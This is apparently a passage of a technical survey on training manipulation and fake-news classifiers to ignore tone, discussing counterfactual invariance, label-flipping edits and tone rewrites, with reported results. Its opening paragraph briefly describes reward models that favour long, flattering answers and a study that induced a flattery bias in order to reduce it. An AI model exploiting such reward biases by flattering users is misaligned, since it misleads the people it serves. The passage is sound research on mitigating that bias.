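Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, have a similar bias toward long and flattering answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same definition and both penalties to reward models. To induce a flattery bias, they built data in which "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They report that the method reduced bias toward length, flattery and other features. For length, they sorted answers into bins and summed the MMD over all pairs of bins, which would also work for degrees of heat or certainty.

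### What the guarantee for new data leaves out

Invariance is attractive because an invariant classifier should carry over to new sources of text. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data is also the best invariant classifier in other settings. Those settings must have the same causal structure, but the non-causal correlation between tone and label may be stronger, weaker or reversed.

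The proof also assumes that the share of manipulative texts is the same in training and in use, which is unlikely for datasets built by searching for manipulation. When MentalManip's annotators all agreed on a dialogue, they judged it manipulative 69% of the time. Ordinary conversation surely contains far less manipulation, so the guarantee doesn't cover a classifier trained on those dialogues and installed in a messaging app. A developer who knows the new share can often correct for the change separately by moving the threshold for flagging a text.

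The theory also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by tone is statistically independent of tone, except for correlations that run through the label. This can be false in practice. For example, a gas leak makes people write about gas and write in capitals, so the topic and the tone share a cause. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method then discards more information than necessary. Here, a penalty meant to remove the effect of capitals could also suppress evidence that the danger is real.

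### The price of ignoring useful tone

Even when these assumptions hold, invariance can reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues compare the invariant classifier with the one that has the best worst-case result across all settings with the same causal structure. Their Theorem 4.4 shows that the two can differ, because an invariant classifier ignores tone even when tone is informative in every setting.

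The proof uses a feature that occurs only when a text has both the label and the property that seems irrelevant. For example, if an angry rebuke occurred only in messages that were both heated and manipulative, it would identify manipulation with certainty on every platform. But if messages contained no other evidence, an invariant classifier would have to give them all the same score, equal to the overall share of manipulative messages.

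In real messages, wording is less decisive evidence of manipulation. Suppose 100 messages make the same request, 50 in guilt-tripping wording and 50 in plain wording. Of the guilt-tripping messages, 35 (70%) are manipulative, compared with 15 (30%) of the plain ones. An invariant classifier must label all 100 the same way, so it gets 50 right either way. A tone-aware classifier flags the guilt-tripping messages and passes the plain ones, so it gets 35 of each right, or 70 in total.

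Whether the extra 20 points carry over to another platform depends on why the gap exists. If the wording itself makes the messages manipulative, the gap should persist. If the gap came from how researchers collected the messages, it may disappear or reverse. When it disappears, the tone-aware classifier falls to 50%, the same as the invariant one. When it reverses completely, the tone-aware classifier falls to 30%, while the invariant one stays at 50%. If persistence and complete reversal were the only possibilities, ignoring tone would raise expected accuracy only if reversal were more likely. A developer who cares most about the worst case might still prefer invariance.

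A classifier loses less by ignoring tone when content is more informative, and it would lose nothing if the claims in a message settled its label. Theorem 4.4 also shows that if the correlation between tone and label is purely spurious and both labels occur with every tone, the invariant classifier is the best choice for the worst case, given the conditions of the earlier guarantee. Invariance is therefore much better suited to detecting false claims about vouchers than to detecting guilt trips.

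### Why passing the statistical test does not establish invariance

A classifier trained with the right penalty may still not be invariant, even if its MMD on new texts is close to zero. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that invariance implies independence, but that independence puts no limit on how far a classifier can be from invariance.

Their simplest example has a binary cause and a binary outcome, which here can be the tone and the verdict. The classifier can then flag a text in both tones, in neither, only when it is heated, or only when it is calm. Suppose it flags half of the heated texts and half of the calm ones. It might be flagging half of all texts in both tones and the rest in neither, for a flip rate of zero. Or it might be flagging half of all texts only when they are heated and the other half only when they are calm, for a flip rate of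 100%. If each text is available in only one tone, these two cases produce the same statistics.

A classifier that flags few texts must have a low flip rate, even if every flag depends on tone. If it flags 10% of texts in each tone, its flip rate can't exceed 20%. At that maximum, it never flags both the heated and calm versions of the same text.

The same problem affects a result for reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a model whose average reward for answers to math problems hardly changed with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). Padding could still have raised or lowered the reward for individual answers, as long as the gains and losses canceled out.

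Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs do not depend on the irrelevant property. If tone affected every variable in a text, an invariant classifier would therefore almost always have to give every text the same answer.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have probability zero if one picks the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range. Fawkes and Evans give an exception in which the irrelevant property adds 2 to a number, which doesn't change the outcome because the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even. Paraphrase may be an exception of this kind, since "dog" and "cur" are different words for the same animal. The probabilities in language aren't picked at random, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful invariant classifiers for text. It does mean that a developer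 can't assume a text has a tone-free part just because its statistics look right.

Flip rates on pairs of texts, such as the 1.4% that Veitch and colleagues measured, avoid this gap. Their pairs were exact because they had created the suffixes themselves, but a flip rate for tone is only as reliable as the rewrites used to make the pairs.

### Tone that is necessary but not sufficient

For some messages, a zero flip rate would be a defect. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that a good model must use many of the features that researchers call spurious. They describe a feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if someone replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone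 added the feature.

Necessity and sufficiency are both low for a director's name in a film review, since changing the name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is often necessary for a negative review but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the words around it. Anger in a message may be similar. Suppose a calm rewrite would make 70 of 100 angry, manipulative messages harmless, while an angry rewrite would make only 20 of 100 calm, harmless messages manipulative. Anger then has a necessity of 70% and a sufficiency of 20%, so a classifier should take it into account but shouldn't flag a message for anger alone.

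Joshi and colleagues show that standard remedies affect irrelevant and necessary features differently. Their models had to say whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The irrelevant feature was "!!" at the end of some second sentences, and the necessary one was the overlap in words between the two sentences. They balanced the labels, trained models on examples with one value of a feature and tested them on examples with the other. Accuracy was similar with and without "!!", but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training.

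They also tried concept erasure, repeatedly removing the directions in the representation that a linear classifier could use to detect a feature. Erasing "!!" barely affected the task. Erasing word overlap came with a large drop in accuracy on the hardest group, high-overlap pairs in which the first sentence doesn't imply the second. If anger is necessary for some manipulation labels, erasing it should cause a similar drop in accuracy.

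A developer might therefore prefer to balance the data and then check that tone is hard to read from the representation. That check can mislead too. Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a linear classifier could extract each feature, with higher scores for features that were easier to extract. After they balanced the data by discarding examples, the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, but the score for word overlap hardly changed, from 3.5 to 3.6. A classifier may need to represent a feature to use it correctly, as a model must represent "not" to understand "not good," so finding tone in its representation doesn't show that it misuses tone.

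We can't tell from correlations in the data which kind of feature tone is. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that informativeness and invariance are separate properties. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although swapping the dish would leave the sentiment unchanged. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in good and bad reviews, negation on its own doesn't predict sentiment, but adding or removing it reverses the sentiment.

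The gas-leak and toaster messages have the same structure as the negation example. Tone was uncorrelated with the label across the four messages, yet it mattered in every one. So a developer who balances a dataset until tone no longer predicts the label has not shown that tone is irrelevant. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the correlations that matter.

Testing has to reflect that knowledge. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should reverse it. A classifier that ignored anger would pass every invariance test on capital letters and exclamation marks but fail a sensitivity test that turned "Please don't ask me that again" into "How DARE you ask me that again?!"

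For necessary features, Joshi and colleagues recommend caution with another common test, which keeps the feature fixed and varies the label. Something else in the text has to change to produce the new label, and that change may be difficult in itself. One of their models correctly classified 56.2% of high-overlap pairs without implication in a purpose-built test set, but 93.6% of such pairs in the ordinary data. The purpose-built pairs used constructions that were rare in training, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors." Similarly, a test set of heated honest messages could make a manipulation classifier look biased against heat if the subject matter were unfamiliar.

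### Whether data can separate content from style

All of this assumes that a text has a part that tone doesn't affect. A model can find that part by itself only if content and style are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine each of them, up to a recoding that loses no information. Without further assumptions they are not identifiable, because a model can reproduce a collection of texts perfectly while some of the content is encoded in the variable meant to represent style.

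Pairs of texts with the same content and different styles make the problem much easier, but they are expensive to collect. Some researchers do without pairs by assuming that content and style are statistically independent. Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, object that style depends on the subject, since reviewers praise food as "tasty" and films as "thrilling." Their theory allows this dependence and assumes instead that style influences fewer features of a text than content does, and that the two influences overlap only partly. This is plausible for a single "damn" in a long message but less obvious for a message written entirely in capitals, although Yan and colleagues argue that content usually matters more than style in the choice of each word.

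In *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume several collections of data with the same mix of content but sufficiently different styles, and a smooth, reversible process that combines content and style into data. They do not need independence or sparse influence. Under their assumptions, a model that reproduces all the collections can recover the content. To recover the style as well, they also assume that a tiny change in content and a tiny change in style always move the data in perpendicular directions. If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the model still recovers the content, but its style variable may contain traces of content.

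The method is applied mainly to images, which can change by tiny amounts. Words change in whole steps, so the assumption would have to hold for some numerical representation of the text. A bigger obstacle is that the two collections must have the same mix of content. In the invented training set, 80% of heated texts are manipulative but only 20% of calm ones, so a developer couldn't use the heated and calm texts as the two collections. This correlation between tone and manipulation is the reason to separate style from content, but it also violates the assumption that the separation depends on. Two news outlets covering the same events in different tones would be a better source.

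Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, study text directly, asking, for example, which wording changes would make a course description attract more students without changing what the course covers. They let the user define content, and note that sentiment can reasonably count as either content or style. Their method trains one representation for content and another for style. Texts with the same content should get similar content representations, texts with the same style should get similar style representations, and the original must be recoverable from the two together. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, meeting all three requirements perfectly separates content from style, though they don't expect perfection in practice. Someone also has to supply information about which texts share content or style.

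Existing tools for representing style do not fully separate it from content. Wibisono and Wang tested two published style representations on simple sentences about food or drink, each with a positive or negative adjective chosen independently of the topic. Classifiers that received only the style representation identified the topic 97% of the time with one tool and 96% with the other, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer who removed everything in such a representation from a manipulation classifier would remove some of the content along with the tone.

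Wibisono and Wang also assume that any content can occur in any style. They note that if every positive review were about food and every negative one about drinks, separating sentiment from topic would be difficult or impossible. The assumption is reasonable for the false claim about the voucher, but not for "This will cause harm" or "How DARE you ask me that again?!", whose tone can't be changed without changing their meaning or effect. More data would not help with such messages until someone had decided whether the certainty or the anger counts as content.

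## Experiments with edits that flip the label and keep the tone

A developer can weaken the link between tone and label by having a person or a language model edit each training text just enough to reverse its correct label. The developer then trains the classifier on both the original and the edited version, each with its own label. Anything the editor left unchanged appears once under each label, so it can't help the classifier tell the two versions apart.

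In the invented set of 1,000 texts, 400 heated texts are manipulative and 100 are honest. Editing each one to flip its label adds 400 heated honest texts and 100 heated manipulative ones, which makes 500 of each. The calm texts balance in the same way. The tone-only rule's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Unlike the penalties Veitch and colleagues proposed, this method doesn't require a tone label for each text.

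The result depends on editors keeping the tone. Editors who think of manipulation as heated may calm a message down when making it honest, or heat it up when making it manipulative. If they did this to half of the 400 heated manipulative texts and half of the 400 calm honest ones, a classifier using only tone would score 70% on the enlarged set. If they did it to all 800, that classifier would score 90%, so the edits would have strengthened the link between tone and label.

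The heated message "Take the 150-dollar voucher NOW! It's all that's left, and after tonight there'll be NOTHING!" contains two false claims, because a 420-dollar refund is also available and both offers are open until Friday. An editor might change it to "Take the 150-dollar voucher or the 420-dollar refund NOW! They're all that's left, and after Friday there'll be NOTHING!" This corrects both claims and keeps the capitals, the exclamation marks and most of the words.

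Even this short edit is difficult. The editor has to know what the airline offers. Correcting only the deadline would not be enough, because the message would still hide the refund. "NOW!" could also count as false urgency when the customer has until Friday, in which case the edit has not flipped the label. The editor could instead recommend the refund over the voucher, but if editors always did that, the classifier could learn that messages in favor of refunds are honest. Some messages, such as "How DARE you ask me that again?!", have no suitable edit, because an edit that keeps the anger probably keeps the manipulation too.

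### Edited film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried the method on film reviews in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Each revised review had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes. The researchers read all of them and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed.

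This gave them 1,707 original reviews for training and one revision of each. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that used only word frequencies, on the originals. It scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's score fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. After training on both versions, the simple classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions, and BERT scored 88.5% and 95.1%.

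The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, so text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues compared models trained on a combined set of original and revised reviews with models trained on an equal number of originals. Across five kinds of model and three new sources, the models trained on the combined set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Its accuracy on original film reviews fell slightly, from 90.2% to 88.5%.

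When trained on the original reviews alone, the simple classifier treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so they no longer predicted sentiment in the combined set of original and edited reviews. Exclamation marks would presumably lose their influence in the same way if editors left them alone.

However, the models in this experiment learned to ignore genre. The experiment does not show that models can learn to ignore affect, because the label was sentiment and the workers changed affect on purpose, often by replacing words like "bad" and "worst" with words like "great" and "amazing." Some edits changed certainty, such as one that turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic," and others added sarcastic quotation marks.

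The edits also left traces that let BERT distinguish original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier could combine such traces with tone to predict the label. In the enlarged invented set, 80% of the original heated texts are manipulative, but 80% of the edited heated texts are honest, and the calm texts show the reverse pattern. A classifier that recognized edited texts perfectly could therefore label 80% of the set correctly without using the content. If it recognized them with BERT's 77.3% accuracy, it would label about 66% correctly.

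### Why the gains can disappear

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on those edits helps models handle text from new sources. They trained separate models of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,700 original pairs, on 8,300 pairs made up of the originals and their edits, and on 8,300 unedited pairs. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task drawn from ten other sources.

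Adding edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but adding the same number of ordinary pairs worked just as well. The edits also brought less variety. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. This is a natural result of asking for minimal changes. If an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. (The builders of MNLI collected its sentence pairs in much the same way as the training pairs, so some shortcuts may work on both, which would flatter the ordinary data.)

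The model trained with edits even did worse on one test than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. In ordinary data for this task, words like "not" often occur in contradictions, so models learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation without changing the answer.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation based on a simple mathematical model. The label y is 1 or −1. Each text has robust features x_r, which predict the label in every dataset, and spurious features x_s, whose correlation with the label varies between datasets. Both follow normal distributions whose means depend on the label:

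x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I) and x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

A linear model fitted to this data uses both the robust and the spurious features. Suppose an editor flips the label of every text by shifting its robust features by −2yμ_r, which moves them to the values typical of the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. A linear model fitted to the originals and edits together gives the spurious features a weight of zero, as the developer wanted.

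The trouble starts when the editor changes only some of the robust features. The others then appear equally often with both labels, just like the spurious features, and the model ignores them too. Let μ_r1 be the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited features. Joshi and He prove that if every feature has a variance of 1 and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, such incomplete edits lead to a larger error than no edits at all when

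‖μ_r1‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

The error here is the squared difference between the model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. It is measured on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. In this setting, edits help only if they cover at least about 77% of the robust signal, measured by squared length.

Training on edits that flip the label and keep the tone creates a serious problem, because the classifier will learn to ignore any evidence that editors habitually leave unchanged, not just tone. For example, if editors always made messages honest by correcting false deadlines, the classifier could learn to check deadlines and overlook calmly worded guilt trips.

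Joshi and He found the same pattern in real edits. They sorted the edited sentence pairs by type of change, such as inserting words, replacing a word or changing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions but only 55.0% on pairs where the editor changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs scored 74.9% on the insertions and 69.3% on the negation changes. Accuracy on MNLI improved when the training set included more types of edit but stayed the same size.

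Edits beat ordinary pairs only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edits and 59.7% without them, but RoBERTa, the stronger model, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. Joshi and He suggest that better pretrained models can already learn a wide range of features from ordinary examples. If so, edits may help current models even less, since they have learned from far more text than RoBERTa.

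The edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, probably because adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. On MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training with edits. Similarly, an editor asked to make an honest message manipulative might add "NOW!", so a developer should check whether tone still differs between the labels after editing.

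### Sexism and hate speech

The evidence closest to manipulation detection comes from *People Make Better Edits* (2023), in which Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues trained classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech. Film reviews and sentence pairs are quite unlike manipulation, but moderators use these classifiers in similar ways to manipulation classifiers, and hostile wording can mislead both.

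The human edits came from earlier research, in which crowd workers rewrote sexist posts and experts edited posts for a hate speech dataset. Sen and colleagues compared them with edits from three language models: ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to produce altered sentences. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. All the sexism edits turned sexist posts into non-sexist ones. The training sets for each task were all the same size, so edits replaced some original posts instead of adding to them.

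The researchers trained RoBERTa five times on each set and tested it on posts from the original source, three other collections for sexism and four for hate speech, plus HateCheck, a suite of deliberately difficult cases. Classifiers trained with human edits did worse on the original source but better on almost all the others. This would be expected if the edits had removed shortcuts that worked only on the original source, though Sen and colleagues did not measure which shortcuts the classifiers had stopped using.

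On posts from other sources, training on human edits gave the best average results for hate speech, while a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits worked nearly as well as human ones, but those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice gave poor results. When ChatGPT labelled posts itself after being given a few examples, it often beat the trained classifiers. However, some of the test posts may have been in its training data, and it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release.

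Many of the automatic edits failed to flip the label. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women," which is still a sexist generalization. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits from each model for each task. Overall, 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits did not change the correct label. ChatGPT's failure rates were lower, at 14% and 42%, so roughly four out of five edits from the other two models failed. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and newer models probably fail less often.

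A developer can't detect failed flips by counting texts by tone and label. If a language model edited all 1,000 texts in the invented set and failed 42% of the time, the enlarged set would still appear to contain 500 texts for each combination of tone and label, but 420 of its 2,000 labels would be wrong.

*AutoCAD* (2022) screens out failed edits by keeping an edit only if a trained classifier predicts the intended label. But a classifier that relies on tone will reject the edits the developer needs. If the filter followed the tone-only rule, it would reject all 400 new heated honest texts and all 400 new calm manipulative ones. It would keep only the 200 edits that fit the old pattern, and tone alone would score 83% on the resulting data, slightly more than before any editing. Sen and colleagues recommend human checks instead, but these have the same weakness if tone also misleads the checkers.

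Both people and ChatGPT often removed sexism by deleting words for women or men, which can teach a classifier to associate gender words with sexism and flag harmless posts that contain them. Human edits for sexism and ChatGPT's edits for both tasks also added or removed many emotional words, so affect did not stay constant when the label changed. In one example, ChatGPT turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." This edit removes the dislike along with the sexism, so a classifier trained on such pairs could learn to detect dislike.

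### Newer methods that build on label flips

In 2025, two groups combined label flips written by language models with other techniques. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, create two new versions of each training text. GPT-4o-mini writes a label flip, and a program makes a masked copy by replacing some of the less important words, such as "the" and "for," with a placeholder. Training then moves the original's representation closer to that of the masked copy and further from that of the flip. The loss is

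L = (1 − λ)L_CE + λL_CL, with L_CL = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α).

Here L_CE is the usual classification loss, x is the original, x⁺ is the masked copy and x⁻ is the flip. The function d measures the distance between two representations, averaged over the texts, and λ sets the weight of the distances. L_CL is zero when flips are at least a margin α further from the originals than masked copies are.

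Bae and colleagues tested the method on the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected, and compared it with methods that add altered copies of a text with the same label. The table shows accuracy on the revised reviews and average accuracy on four other sources.

| What the training set adds to the originals | Revised film reviews | Four other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.3% | 85.6% |
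| Copies with random word swaps, deletions and synonyms | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Label flips by people | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| Label flips by a language model and masked copies | 95.9% | 92.2% |

The full method did best, but random word changes led to higher accuracy on the other sources than human edits that flip the label. When Bae and colleagues used only the label-flipping edits from a language model, average accuracy on those sources was 89.6%, also slightly below random word changes. Adding varied text can therefore produce a similar gain, so an improvement on new sources does not show that label-flipping edits have removed a particular shortcut.

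The sexism results show the opposite problem, with a large gain on flipped texts and a small one elsewhere. Accuracy on flipped texts rose from 49.2% for a model trained only on originals to 88.5% with the new method and 91.8% with human-written flips. On sexist and non-sexist statements from another source, the three scores were 81.0%, 83.4% and 83.1%.

Bae and colleagues did not test tone, and their way of choosing words to mask might not work for it. They delete all words of one grammatical class and check how much an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, they treat that class as irrelevant. But a classifier trained on data with a style confound may get much worse without interjections or punctuation because it relies on them. The method would then treat them as relevant and leave them unmasked.

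*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that edits be minimal in order to get more variety. A language model breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "burger, feels, fresh." The method then finds the words that matter most to the predictions of several trained classifiers. It treats a word as real evidence for the label if most of the classifiers rely on it, and as a possible shortcut if only some do. The language model changes the triples that contain real evidence, keeps those that contain possible shortcuts, and writes a new text with the opposite label.

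Jin and colleagues' method raised BERT's score on the revised film reviews from 52.3% to 87.2%. The starting score is surprisingly low, since Kaushik and colleagues got 82.2% from BERT with 1,707 original reviews. The improvement might be smaller with a better baseline. Jin and colleagues also used the method to swap gender words, which improved BERT's score on a test of gender stereotypes from 58.6 to 51.4, where 50 is ideal. They did not extensively check whether the language model had changed the triples correctly, so the share of failed flips is unknown.

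The shortcuts in these tests were gender words and words that mattered to only some of the classifiers, not tone. A separate experiment involved formality, but its task was to rewrite informal sentences as formal ones, so formality was the goal rather than a shortcut.

The majority vote could also fail when the confound is style. In the invented set of 1,000 texts, tone is such a strong cue that most classifiers would probably rely on words like "NOW." The method would then treat those words as real evidence and change them along with the label. Jin and colleagues let developers add known shortcuts by hand, so a developer could list heated words. But a triple such as "voucher, is, only compensation left" leaves out capitals and exclamation marks, so the language model that writes the new text has to set its tone without that information.

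## Experiments with rewrites that change the tone and keep the label

Tone rewrites balance the training data in much the same way as label-flipping edits. If a developer added an opposite-tone rewrite of every text in the invented set of 1,000 and kept each label the same, the tone-only rule's accuracy would again fall from 80% to 50%. The developer can also penalize any difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions of a text, which trains for counterfactual invariance directly.

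The most direct tests of this method come from fake-news detection, not manipulation detection. Fake-news classifiers judge whether an article is real or fake, and a false report stays false when it is rewritten in a calmer tone. The same is true of false claims used to manipulate, so the results should apply to messages like the one calling the 150-dollar voucher the only compensation left. They apply poorly to messages that manipulate through anger or guilt, because a calm version of those messages may be harmless.

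### Training on the same news in several tones

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) first attacked existing detectors by having GPT-3.5 rewrite real test articles in the style of the National Enquirer, a tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. A detector that associates sensational wording with fake news will tend to get both wrong. The rewrites lowered the F1 scores of all 13 detectors they tried, by up to 38 points.

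Their remedy, SheepDog, also uses GPT-3.5 to write two new versions of each training article. One is in a sober tone, chosen at random from "objective and professional" and "neutral." The other is in a heated tone, either "emotionally triggering" or "sensational." RoBERTa then scores all three versions, and training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the usual classification loss on the original article. L_style uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to compare the prediction for each rewrite with the prediction for the original. L_style is zero when all three predictions agree.

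L_attr is meant to make the classifier attend to content. GPT-3.5 marks which of four problems each fake training article has: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, or inconsistency with reputable sources. The classifier has to predict these marks as well as the label. Real articles are automatically marked as having none of these problems, so their marks add no information beyond the label. GPT-3.5 may also infer "biased opinion" partly from tone.

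Wu and colleagues tested each part separately on three datasets. PolitiFact covers political claims, GossipCop covers celebrity gossip, and the fake articles in LUN are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table gives F1 scores on the articles rewritten in the styles of the National Enquirer and CNN.

| Training | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
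| With reasons only | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| With rewrites only | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| With both | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

The rewrites produce nearly all of the gain. On LUN they account for 32.4 of the 33.2 points, and the reasons on their own add less than one point on any dataset. The reasons may still help a person check the verdict, which is another purpose Wu and colleagues give for them.

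Training classifiers to ignore tone raised F1 on the original articles by about one point on PolitiFact, two on GossipCop and 11 on LUN. Wu and colleagues attribute the LUN gain to its training and test articles coming from different publishers, so that learning a publisher's style doesn't help at test time. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

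Varying the tone helped more than varying the wording. On the rewritten LUN articles, plain BERT scored in the mid-50s and BERT trained with SheepDog scored 80.4. A comparison method, which trains BERT to give the same prediction for an article and a copy machine-translated into another language and back, scored 62.2. That comparison helps check whether any varied text would have worked as well, since random word changes did about as well as label-flipping edits in one of the experiments on film reviews.

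The choice of tones matters too. When Wu and colleagues used "emotionally triggering" as the only heated tone in training, F1 on LUN was about 77. With "sensational" instead, it was about 86. The test articles imitated a tabloid, so "sensational" was probably the closer match. This suggests that the classifier learned to ignore the tones it had practiced on, more than tone in general. (On the other two datasets the choice made a difference of about one point or less.)

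GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the test articles, so the classifier may have adapted to that model's style. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment using Llama 2 for the training rewrites. F1 was nearly unchanged on PolitiFact and GossipCop and fell from 85.6 to 81.9 on LUN, so most of the gain doesn't depend on using the same model for both. The PolitiFact results are weak evidence because the test set has only 90 articles (20% of 450), and the gain of 4.8 points amounts to about four of them.

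F1 doesn't measure how many verdicts flip, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. On LUN, SheepDog's F1 fell from 93.0 on the original articles to 85.6 on the rewritten ones, so roughly 7% of its verdicts must have changed, and possibly many more. SheepDog is much less sensitive to tone than plain RoBERTa, but tone still affects its verdicts.

### Reversing the link between formality and the label

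Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set a harsher test in *Truth over Tricks*. They had Llama 3 write formal and informal versions of the texts in 16 misinformation datasets. In the training data, every fake text was formal and every real one informal. The test data reversed this, so a classifier that relied only on formality would score 0%. They then repeated the experiment with the two styles swapped and averaged the results.

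DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, came close to that. Its average accuracy was 80.2% in the ordinary setting and 6.7% in the reversed one. Wan and colleagues call this shortcut "tone," but it covers only formality. They tested positive and negative sentiment, which is closer to affect, separately, and DeBERTa scored 19.2% on that test. They did not vary certainty. For example, a formal rewrite that begins "It is hereby clarified that" and its informal version, which begins "So, to set the record straight," deny the same rumor with equal confidence.

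Further tests showed that the classifiers had learned the shortcut itself. After training on texts with a sentiment shortcut, DeBERTa became better at telling positive from negative texts in two unrelated datasets, although nobody had trained it to do so.

To fix this, they had the language model rewrite every text again before both training and testing. They tried three instructions. "Paraphrase" asks for the same content in other words, "summary" asks for the facts without sentiment or intonation, and "neutral" asks for an emotionally neutral version. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy in the reversed setting.

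| Shortcut | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |

Wan and colleagues report the first improvement as 679%, which is correct but misleading. DeBERTa went from being almost always wrong to about 50% accuracy, which is what guessing would score because the labels are roughly balanced. It recovered 62% of the accuracy it had lost. For sentiment, its accuracy stayed below chance under all three instructions, so the rewritten texts must still have contained traces of the old sentiment. Paraphrasing hardly helped there, presumably because a faithful paraphrase preserves the sentiment of the original.

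Two rewrites can work better than one. On a dataset of tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa scored 44.8% against the sentiment shortcut with the neutral rewrite alone and 69.2% when a summary followed it. But rewriting also loses information. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to imitate young or elderly authors, it mostly failed, so there was little shortcut to remove. DeBERTa scored 74.6% without rewrites to remove the shortcut and between 69.5% and 72.2% with them.

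The language model rewrites the test texts too, so these results measure the classifier and the rewriter together. They don't show that the classifier learned to ignore tone. A moderator using this method would have to run every incoming message through a language model first, which would remove the anger from a message like "How DARE you ask me that again?!" before it reached the classifier. SheepDog needs rewrites only during training and then classifies original messages.

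The set-up is also extreme, because formality predicted the label perfectly in training and the classifier never saw a text for which the shortcut failed. When Wan and colleagues mixed in texts that broke the pattern, accuracy rose sharply. A classifier might therefore do noticeably better with the invented set of 1,000 texts, where 20% break the pattern. The reported scores are generous, though, because they are the best of five runs, not the average. DeBERTa was also frozen, so training changed only a small classifier on top of it. Wu and colleagues trained the whole model, which may have given it more room to learn other features.

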